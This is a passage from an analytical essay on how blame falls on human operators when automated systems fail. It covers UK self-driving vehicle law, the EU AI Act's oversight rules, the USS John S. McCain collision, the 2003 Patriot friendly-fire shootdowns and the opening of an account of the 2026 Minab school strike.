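The user is at greater legal risk when the car behaves exactly as the regulator approved. In an example from the Commissions, a car gets no response to its alarm and stops in a motorway lane, as its designers intended. Its user could be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily, and possibly of careless or even dangerous driving. That may be fair to someone who ignored a clear alarm for ten seconds, but it would not be fair to someone who had just had a stroke. The general criminal law usually protects drivers in unforeseeable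 medical emergencies, but the Commissions described how it does so as complex and uncertain.

### Careless users and disputed handovers

According to PoliticsHome's *Law Commissions analysis of responses to automated vehicle consultation*, around half of those who responded on the subject in the first consultation opposed any relaxation of the law on distracted driving for Level 3 cars. In a later round, some questioned whether anyone could safely take over a moving car without much more than ten seconds' notice. They argued that users would tire from having nothing to do and lose their skills as they drove less.

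The Law Commissions replied that users would become liable again when the transition period ended, which gives them a reason to respond, and that the car would have to reduce the danger if they did not. Companies would also have to disclose data on how likely users were to miss a demand. This answers the worry about inattention well, since a car that depends on an attentive user should never receive authorisation, but it is weaker on the loss of skill. The threat of prosecution may make people stop reading email, but it does not give them driving practice, and the car's emergency stop does not help someone who takes over promptly and drives badly.

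A second objection is that users will still be blamed for what happens at the handover. The law firm Freshfields (2022) expected it to be hard to decide who was responsible when a car returned control because it could not handle a situation. The Act makes this easier by tying the change of responsibility to a fixed period. A court often needs to know only when the car began demanding that the user take over and when the user did so, not what a more alert person would have noticed.

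Under section 51 of the Act, users who claim immunity must show that they were users-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. They will depend on the car's records. The UN lane-keeping rules require the car to log when the system issues a demand and when it switches on or off. But in 2022 the Commissions warned that early systems might fail to register a collision with a pedestrian, and that no rule required cars to record what their sensors had detected.

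The company whose conduct is in question will probably hold much of this evidence, as Tesla did in the Florida case. The Act lets the government make companies share data with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers, but that provision does not mention users who need the data for their defence. If anyone becomes a moral crumple zone under this law, it will most likely be someone who cannot prove that the car was driving.

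### Marketing a car as self-driving

Two further offences concern what companies tell drivers. Section 78 bans the use of certain words to market vehicles that are not authorised as self-driving. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* lists the words as "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". Section 79 covers any marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself, whatever words it uses.

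"Autopilot" is not on the list, so a case against that name would have to rely on section 79. Tesla's 2016 commercial looks like a clearer example of what that section is meant to stop. The Act helps people who supervise driver-assistance systems mainly through these offences. They might correct a driver's beliefs about the car, but they would not have made Tesla lock McGee out for longer.

### What applies now in Britain and the EU

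Nobody in Britain had the new immunity by early December 2026, because it depends on the government authorising vehicles under Part 1 of the Act, which had not come into force. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government intends to implement the Act in 2027. Rules against tampering with self-driving equipment took effect at the start of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May. The list of banned marketing terms takes effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

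Uber and the British company Wayve have started carrying passengers in London. Lewis (2026), in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, reported in September that drivers remained on board. If their job is to watch the road and step in, they are in much the same legal position as Vasquez, and the immunity would not cover them even if it were in force.

The European Union's AI Act keeps the human supervisor and tries to equip them better. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those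 used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cars mostly come under separate EU rules. The two articles cover most of what real control requires, but neither guarantees the overseer a minimum time to act, as a British transition demand must, and neither grants immunity. A trained overseer with a stop button but only a few seconds to use it could therefore be easier to blame than an untrained one with no button.

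## USS John S. McCain: a captain convicted after a collision involving touchscreen controls

On 21 August 2017, the crew of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain believed they had lost the steering near Singapore, although it worked throughout. About three minutes later, the ship collided with the Alnic MC, a 30,000-ton tanker, and ten sailors died. An override button on the bridge would have restored control of the steering, but nobody there pressed it in time, partly because many of them thought it sent control to the stern.

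The Navy charged the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, with negligent homicide, but dropped that charge when he agreed to plead guilty to dereliction of duty. It also prosecuted Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, who had been given about an hour of instruction on the ship's touchscreens and then had to train other sailors to use them.

### The touchscreens and the backup mode

The McCain's helmsman steered with a wheel and set the speed on a touchscreen. Both were part of the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), which the defence company Northrop Grumman developed. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the Navy wanted the system largely because it needed fewer people. A destroyer's bridge could hold a dozen or more sailors, but the IBNS would let as few as three navigate the ship.

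In 2016 the McCain became the first ship in the Navy's Japan-based 7th Fleet to receive the IBNS. By March 2017 its engineers were calling the system "unstable". In August it issued alerts 63 times, mostly about the steering, though the crew fixed most of the problems quickly. Because of staff shortages, Sanchez's superiors had waived the requirement to carry a specially trained technician, and the crew usually dealt with faults by rebooting. When the ship collided, it was heading for a port where technicians were waiting to examine the system.

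The crew could steer from several stations, and the rules for transferring control depended on the mode. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to confirm a transfer. In backup manual mode, any station could take the steering without consent from the station that had it. This mode was meant for emergencies, such as an attack that destroyed the bridge, when sailors elsewhere would need to take over immediately.

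Sanchez ordered the ship into backup manual mode at 4:36 a.m., about 45 minutes before the accidental transfer. Miller and colleagues attribute the order to his loss of trust in the system after months of false alarms, the latest a minute earlier. The NTSB's report, MAR-19/01, gives a different account, quoted in The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019). Sanchez said that the backup mode gave a "more direct form of communication" between the console and the steering, and that his crew was more comfortable with it. He did not tell investigators that the alarms had influenced him.

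The two accounts are compatible, but only the second is based on the reason Sanchez gave. He also told investigators that he and two other captains thought the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. Written guidance named the computer-assisted mode as the normal one, but crews on the McCain and similar ships commonly used the backup. Sanchez chose the backup mode to get more control over his ship. He did not know that it removed a safeguard, and the Navy had not made the danger clear to its captains.

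### How the crew lost track of the steering

The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, published in November 2017, contain a timeline accurate to the second. Dakota Bordeaux, who had enlisted that February, was at the wheel in place of a sailor who wanted a meal. He had steered the ship alone only six times. At about 5:19, Sanchez saw him struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time, and ordered the crew to transfer control of the speed to the neighbouring station, the lee helm. Sanchez had not discussed this change with the crew, and Bordeaux could remember making such a transfer only once or twice.

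At 5:20:39 control of the steering shifted to the lee helm, though Sanchez had wanted Bordeaux to keep it. The NTSB thought someone at the lee helm had probably caused this by accident. The three sailors at the controls all denied it, and no investigation established exactly what had happened. The transfer moved the rudder to center. Because Bordeaux had been holding it slightly to the right against a current, the ship began to turn left. The screens at both stations showed which one had control, but only in a small box of green text, and neither helmsman noticed. Bordeaux found that the wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering, as the Navy had trained him to do.

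The helmsman normally controlled the ship's two propellers with linked, or "ganged", throttles on the screen, so slowing one also slowed the other. While moving the speed controls, the crew also unlinked the throttles without realising it. The lee helmsman told investigators that he remembered ticking the box to link them again, but the ship's data showed that they were still separate. When Sanchez ordered a reduction to 10 knots at 5:22:05, the lee helmsman therefore slowed only the left propeller, and the right one kept its old speed for more than a minute.

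This uneven thrust made the ship turn left much faster. By the Navy's figures, it had turned about 14 degrees in the 85 seconds before Sanchez's order, and it turned another 33 degrees in the next 80. Sanchez later recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudder was centred, unable to understand why the ship was turning.

Sailors at a backup station in the stern took the steering at 5:23:01 without checking its rudder setting, which was 33 degrees to the left. Fifteen seconds later the bridge took control back by mistake, when a sailor finally pressed the override button, thinking it would send control to the stern. The stern regained the steering at 5:23:27. By then the crew had matched the throttles, and right rudder had almost stopped the turn when the tanker hit the destroyer's left side at 5:23:58. The tanker's bow tore into a compartment below the waterline that probably flooded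 in less than a minute, and two of the 12 sailors inside got out.

The crew had some information that could have helped. NTSB staff who visited a similar destroyer could see the propeller-speed displays from almost anywhere on the bridge, according to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of both investigations. Pressing the override button was also the first step in the written procedure for a loss of steering. The officer in charge of the watch skipped it because she thought the system was already in backup manual mode, but the lee helm had taken the steering in computer-assisted mode. The NTSB concluded that pressing the button at once would probably have prevented the collision.

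### Two official explanations

The Navy attributed the collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", according to its summary, quoted in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). The Navy's full report listed three causes, all concerning people on the ship: they lost track of the situation after making mistakes at the controls, broke the international rules for avoiding collisions, and did not know their equipment well enough. The Navy acknowledged that nobody on the bridge, including Sanchez, had proper training in using the console during a steering emergency.

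The NTSB reached a different conclusion in August 2019. In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the board said the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which had led to poor training and inadequate procedures. It said the contributing factors included the crew's loss of awareness, their failure to follow the emergency procedure and the use of backup manual mode.

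The boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted the board's 27 findings, including that the touchscreen design had "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision" and that the instructions on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. Soule adds that the ship's qualification standards did not require sailors to show they could do this. ProPublica's reporters, who built a model of the consoles, write in *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* that the Navy's manual also does not fully describe how to split steering and speed control in backup mode, which is what Sanchez had asked his crew to do.

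The investigators agreed on most of the facts, including that no steering or propulsion equipment had broken. Officially, the system had worked, as had the autopilot on Flight 447. The Navy attributed the accident mainly to what the crew did not know, while the NTSB also asked who should have taught them. The NTSB's explanation is better because the sailors needed a procedure that nobody had written.

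Miller and colleagues report that a wider Navy review, also published in late 2017, found "known vulnerabilities" in how the IBNS shifted steering and thrust. The review also criticised designers for adding automation to save money without considering its effect on operators who were used to older equipment. But a Navy spokesman told ProPublica that the system had not played a major role in the collision, and again cited complacency and indifference.

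Three months after its McCain report, the NTSB reversed the order of blame for the Tempe crash, ranking the operator ahead of the company. One difference is that Vasquez knew how to do her job, whereas the McCain's crew were trying to regain control of a system they did not understand. Still, the McCain report shows that the board could name an institution as the main cause even when that institution's employees had made the final mistakes.

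### The punishments

The Navy removed Sanchez and his second in command, Commander Jesse Sanchez (no relation), from their posts within weeks of the collision. In January 2018 the admiral responsible for further discipline recommended courts-martial for the captain and Butler. The captain faced charges of negligent homicide, hazarding a vessel and dereliction of duty.

On 25 May 2018 Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction, and prosecutors withdrew the other two charges. Simkins (2018), in *Former McCain CO sentenced at court-martial for fatal collision*, reports that the judge gave him a letter of reprimand and took $2,000 a month from his pay for three months, a total of about two-thirds of his monthly base pay. He also had to request retirement. His lawyer had asked for a sentence that reflected "the small slice of responsibility he has", but Sanchez told the court, "I am ultimately responsible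 and stand accountable", according to Stars and Stripes' *Former USS John S. McCain commander pleads guilty*.

Butler had appeared before a military judge the previous day. He was the senior enlisted sailor in charge of the deck department, whose members manned the helm, and he was not on the bridge during the collision. USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* reports that he prepared by getting a tutorial of about an hour from a more experienced helmsman and then reading the technical manuals. No other ship in the 7th Fleet had the IBNS at the time, so he had few people to ask. He testified that he had requested visits from technicians, "but they never showed".

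Part of the charge was that Butler had failed to understand the system properly. Regardless of the touchscreens, he was also at fault for clearing several sailors for duty without proper training because the ship was short of people. They had come from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had different controls. Butler pleaded guilty and asked to keep his rank, which according to Miller and colleagues was worth an extra $200,000 in retirement pay. The judge demoted him by one grade.

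Butler is a nearly pure case of a moral crumple zone. He deserved some blame, because he could have refused to clear the Antietam sailors or warned his captain that he could not train them. But the Navy prosecuted him for not understanding a complex system after giving him an hour of instruction and incomplete manuals.

Bordeaux lost pay and rank and went on probation. He later fell asleep on duty after months of poor sleep and nightmares about the collision, and says the Navy then dismissed him.

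The Navy also fired or forced out five commanders above Sanchez, four of them admirals, after the McCain collision and one two months earlier that killed seven sailors on another destroyer, the USS Fitzgerald. These officers were responsible for operating the ships, but Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who had developed the IBNS or put it into service. The Navy chose Northrop Grumman to install the improved version of the system.

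### What Sanchez got wrong

Sanchez's worst decision, which had little to do with the touchscreens, was to schedule the "Sea and Anchor Detail" too late. The Navy uses this larger team, which includes its most experienced helmsmen, in narrow or crowded waters. Sanchez's navigator, operations officer and second in command had all advised him to post it earlier. He chose 6:00, although the ship would enter the busy shipping lane at about 5:20. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* states that this broke Navy policy. The Navy's investigators thought a collision would have been unlikely if he had posted the team early enough.

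The captain wanted to give his crew more sleep. His lawyer argued that the ship had about 300 sailors when it should have had 339, so they were working excessive hours, according to Task & Purpose's *McCain Skipper Was Fined After Accepting Responsibility For The Collision*. His concern was justified, since the 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24. But his solution left tired and inexperienced sailors at the controls in the most dangerous part of the journey. He could have slowed the ship, which was doing 20 knots when the trouble began, or delayed entering the strait.

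Sanchez made other mistakes. He changed the arrangement of the controls in heavy traffic without preparing the crew, when he could have done it earlier. He had approved the qualifications of two of the Antietam sailors soon after they came aboard, one on the day that sailor arrived. After the report of lost steering, the crew switched on lights to show that the ship was out of control, but nobody warned nearby vessels by radio, although Sanchez's standing orders required it. Nobody sounded the collision alarm before the impact either. The mother of one of the dead sailors, Dustin Doyon, told the court that a minute's warning would have saved them. Sanchez admitted that he should have taken charge and ordered the stern station to steer.

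The captain therefore had the most control in the hours before the accident, when he understood the traffic and could still act on the sound advice he had been given. In the last three minutes he was still in command but did not accurately understand what his ship was doing. He deserves more blame than the Lion Air pilots, and a conviction for dereliction with a modest fine seems proportionate. A homicide conviction would have been much harder to justify because so many of the causes were outside his control.

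The Navy describes a captain's responsibility for his ship as "absolute", although it acknowledged in its report that no single person was fully responsible for the collision. This naval tradition is broader than the legal doctrine of command responsibility, which concerns crimes by subordinates. Sanchez arguably accepted the tradition when he took command. It is a good reason for him to answer for the accident, and it encourages captains to check everything they can. But it does not show how much of the collision was his fault, because a captain could decide when to post extra sailors, though he could not remove the IBNS, rewrite its manual or make technicians come aboard.

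### The return to physical throttles

Before recommending the courts-martial, the Navy sent new instructions to all its destroyers. It warned of accidental transfers of control and told captains to split steering and speed control between two sailors whenever they used the IBNS. Miller and colleagues point out that Sanchez had done this. That is slightly too generous to him, because the NTSB criticized him for making the change close to other ships. A crew can avoid that risk by splitting the controls before reaching heavy traffic.

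In 2018 the Navy also began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations. Such a certificate can be held against the captain who signs it, like the policies that Uber's drivers had to sign, but it is useful if it leads captains to rehearse the transfer. The NTSB recommended that destroyers use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. It also asked for clearer manuals, tests of whether sailors could use every function, and minimum rest periods.

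The Navy had surveyed its sailors about the controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw its shipbuilding programmes, said in August 2019 that their most common request was for physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) quotes him summarising the request as "just give us the throttles that we can use" and calling the existing controls "overly complex". He said shipbuilders had a lot of say in bridge design because no Navy specification covered it.

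The NTSB's reasoning supports the sailors. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the board saying that mechanical throttles give "immediate and tactile feedback". Two levers in different positions would have made it much easier to notice that the propellers were running at different speeds. Levers would not have prevented the first error, because Bordeaux already had a physical wheel and still lost control of the steering. Preventing that error depends on the choice of mode, better training and a clearer display of which station is in control.

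The Navy has been slow to install physical throttles. It planned to fit the first ones to an existing destroyer, the USS Ramage, in the summer of 2020. Miller and colleagues reported that it would refit 32 destroyers over seven years and simplify their touchscreens rather than remove them. The first new ship due to have physical throttles was the USS Ted Stevens, which the Navy did not receive until 29 December 2025, according to NAVSEA's *Navy Accepts Delivery of Future USS Ted Stevens* (2025). The Navy does not seem to have published how many older destroyers now have them.

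## Patriot missiles in 2003: friendly aircraft shot down with crews in nominal control

American soldiers shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The soldiers had a poor grasp of their system, much like the sailors under Sanchez and Butler, who lost track of a console they barely understood. The US Navy prosecuted Sanchez and Butler, but there is no public record that the military punished any of the soldiers.

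### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where two soldiers watch screens. As MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains, its computers calculate the altitude, speed and path of each object the radar detects, and use these to determine whether it is an aircraft or a missile, whether it is hostile and where it will land. The system also sends a coded radio query, known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. An icon shows the operators how the computers have classified each object.

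In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, an arrangement known as having a human "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is only "on the loop". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, because operators have few points at which they can influence the computers' decisions. Operators can still abort a missile in flight.

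Engineers borrowed Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where aircraft also fly and objects are harder to tell apart. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 with guidance against using automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley thinks the war left the Army with unwarranted trust in the automation. He warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

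In 2003 Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,500 flights for every missile. If the system mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of the "missiles" it reported would be friendly aircraft. The board found that the batteries' operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack.

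### The Tornado: about a minute to decide

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

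The ministry did not state the firing mode. It described the battery as operating "autonomously", but it meant that the crew had no direct link to their battalion headquarters. The ministry also described a decision, which suggests that people chose to fire.

The RAF's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of them outside the Patriot crew's control. The computers' definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, although it could have been limited to the threat from Iraq. A descending Tornado fitted that definition. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through another battery's radio and could not see the wider airspace. The missing equipment may also explain why they had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.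 The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, without focusing on false alarms. They had authority and some time but little way to tell that the symbol was wrong, so they deserve very little of the blame.

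Some early accounts blamed the dead airmen. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for the Texas television station CBS 11, reports that soldiers in another battery first heard that the Tornado's crew were at fault. Riggs also reports that news stories said the two men had not turned on their IFF. The RAF board concluded that the navigator had not switched it off, either deliberately or by accident.

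### The F-16: possibly nobody at the controls

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. No other account seems to confirm this. If it is true, the crew saw nothing and had no time to intervene, and the software apparently recognised the F-16 as friendly without them. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* instead described the battery as preparing to fire.

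The Air Force said that the pilot had not known the radar was American. Another pilot complained that the Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis", according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth.

### The F/A-18: an order that fired the missiles

After the Tornado was shot down, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher back to "ready". Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

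This precaution failed on 2 April. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported his jet as an Iraqi missile. The battalion's command centre classified the track the same way. Seconds later, a second battery also detected it and concluded that a missile was heading for its position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes US Central Command, which ran the war, as finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

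The crews' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The physicist Theodore Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries close together had picked up each other's radar signals, which could create false targets. If so, each crew was relying on the others' screens to confirm an error they all shared, a collective form of automation bias.

The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready was enough to fire it. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

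Published accounts say only that there were seconds to make this decision. Riggs's Army sources told him that the operators could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile, but the Patriots launched before anyone had checked. White reported seeing two flashes, and the missiles hit him less than ten seconds later, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News story copied on NBC News Clone. The director therefore had less than ten seconds to abort them.

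A third battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down the other F/A-18 in White's flight. Riggs reports that the battery's screen also showed a ballistic missile, but its officers had more time, examined the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch.

It is less certain that the same check would have saved White. Central Command held that the operators mistook his aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that interference created a track for a missile that did not exist, and that the Patriot's seeker then searched for it and found the jet. On that account, the screen might have shown a believable speed for a missile. An Army board of inquiry nevertheless decided that there was enough evidence to abort after launch.

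The director deserves some blame for giving that order without checking the target or the firing mode. But the decision took seconds, and it depended on a safeguard the Army had improvised less than two weeks earlier.

### Why nobody took the blame

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F/A-18 inquiry, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

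The Army's board had recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for failing to stop the missiles. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and the product of hindsight, and he does not record whether the general issued the reprimand. The Army usually treats such a reprimand as an administrative measure, so Central Command's statement does not quite rule one out. No commander appears to have faced punishment either.

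Combat conditions are only part of the explanation. In April 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, dropped a bomb that killed four Canadian soldiers. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*, a general found him guilty of dereliction of duty for ignoring a direct order, then reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay. By contrast, the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that investigators cleared the pilots of an A-10 that fired on US Marines the day the Tornado was lost, finding that they had acted appropriately on the information they had.

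The soldiers who shot down the Tornado resemble the A-10 pilots because they had followed their rules of engagement. The comparison does not apply to the soldiers who shot down the F/A-18, because Central Command found that soldiers had violated launch procedures.

In that case, it was probably harder to single anyone out for blame because two batteries and a command centre had made the same mistake. A Navy commander's letter criticised the tactical director but also an "institutional failure" to prepare Patriot for a crowded battlefield. Similar failings contributed to the McCain collision, yet Sanchez and Butler were still blamed.

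A more important difference may be how much people already knew about Patriot's errors. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that tests in the early 1990s had revealed communications problems when air defences tried to tell friend from foe. Before the invasion, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but nobody had warned the units in Kuwait, according to an internal Army report. Riggs was in a command post there when an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They told him they had nearly hit a Navy F-18.

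Riggs broadcast this ten months before Central Command published its findings on White's death. Like the operator in Tyler who reproduced the Therac-25's fault, the soldiers could cite a visible malfunction in the machine. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, had worried that low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats, and he said publicly that he did not hold them responsible.

White's widow sued Raytheon in 2007, alleging that a defect in Patriot had killed him. The company answered that the Army had knowingly accepted the system's limits and had concluded that its operators could have prevented the accident by following procedures. It also suggested that White might not have turned on his IFF. Judge Stearns (2008) explains in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* that the Army secretary declared the technical details and rules of engagement state secrets. Stearns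 accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not defend itself without the secret material.

No court therefore compared the operators' share of the fault with the manufacturer's. The crews did not become moral crumple zones, but no one else visibly took responsibility. Army officials had chosen the operating mode and the training, and Hawley had warned them eleven years earlier, so this was not a true responsibility gap.

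### What commanders changed, and what it cost

After White's death, commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF, according to Trench Art. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, also stopped letting them fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot.

Commanders took back control, but they moved the decision up the chain of command and gave the soldiers at the screens little more say in it. They had good reason, because Patriot crews had a poor view of the airspace, whereas an American radar plane had correctly tracked White's aircraft as friendly, according to Raytheon's court filing.

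Hawley writes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission to fire, so the new rule in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". Crews launched no more Patriots in that campaign. The delay caused no deaths, but only because there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

Some soldiers had already stopped trusting the system. The day after White's death, the battery that had shot him down had lost contact with its command centre when its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. It was allowed to fire, but Riggs's sources say its officers held back, and they later believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. If one of the 15 had been a real missile, it would probably have got through.

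Restricting automatic mode to ballistic missiles would not resolve this conflict. The batteries were set that way on 2 April, and the restriction failed because the computers reported a ballistic missile that was not there. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, and for reliable IFF and better links between Patriot and other radars. Hawley still thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot.

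The Army changed its training more slowly than its firing rules. Hawley (2008) notes in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* that friendly aircraft had accounted for two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent. This led Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence centre, to ask for a review of crew performance. He wanted to know how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

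Hawley concluded that nobody can reliably do this job as the Army had designed it. After 1991 the Army had cut the training and experience of its crews, and it drilled them in fixed routines that left them unprepared for unusual cases. Official policy required "positive human control", but in his experience a "warm body" at the console satisfied it. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

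The Army has since added scenarios based on the 2003 shootdowns and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley found that training was not much longer and that soldiers still left the job before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events didn't follow the script.

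## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab: who is blamed when AI helps choose targets

On 28 February 2026, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. American officers had had years to check the building, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute at most to judge what was on their screens. US Central Command, which is running the war, was using AI on a large scale to help find targets, so many people asked whether a machine had picked the school.

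### What officials have admitted

The strike came at about 10:45 a.m. on the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, identified victims by name and counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. American accounts often give a higher toll. In July, about two dozen Democrats cited reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children, in a letter to the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2026). They wrote that, if those reports are right, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

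The investigative group Bellingcat concluded from video and satellite images that an American Tomahawk cruise missile had hit the area, as the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) notes. According to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, the video shows a Tomahawk striking nearby buildings while smoke already rises in the background. It does not establish what hit the school itself. Satellite images showed signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres.

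Officials have said little in public. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings, KTNV reported in March. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said only that the military was investigating and that it never targets civilians. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has come closest to accepting responsibility. He later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

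In March, two anonymous officials told The Intercept (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. One called the strike a "targeting error", in which the military mistook the school for part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A general from outside Central Command then led a fuller investigation. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that Central Command received the findings in April and kept them. The Pentagon had not published them by late September, so most of what follows rests on leaks.

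Cohen's sources also said that the Pentagon had not ordered the usual last stage of a damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant intelligence. They thought the Pentagon's leaders feared another embarrassment. A year earlier, such a review had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. But a US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and might have learned from those accounts.

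### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the base. Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of a CNN report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes satellite images that show the school and the base in one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show what appear to be many people playing in the yard. The school also had a website.

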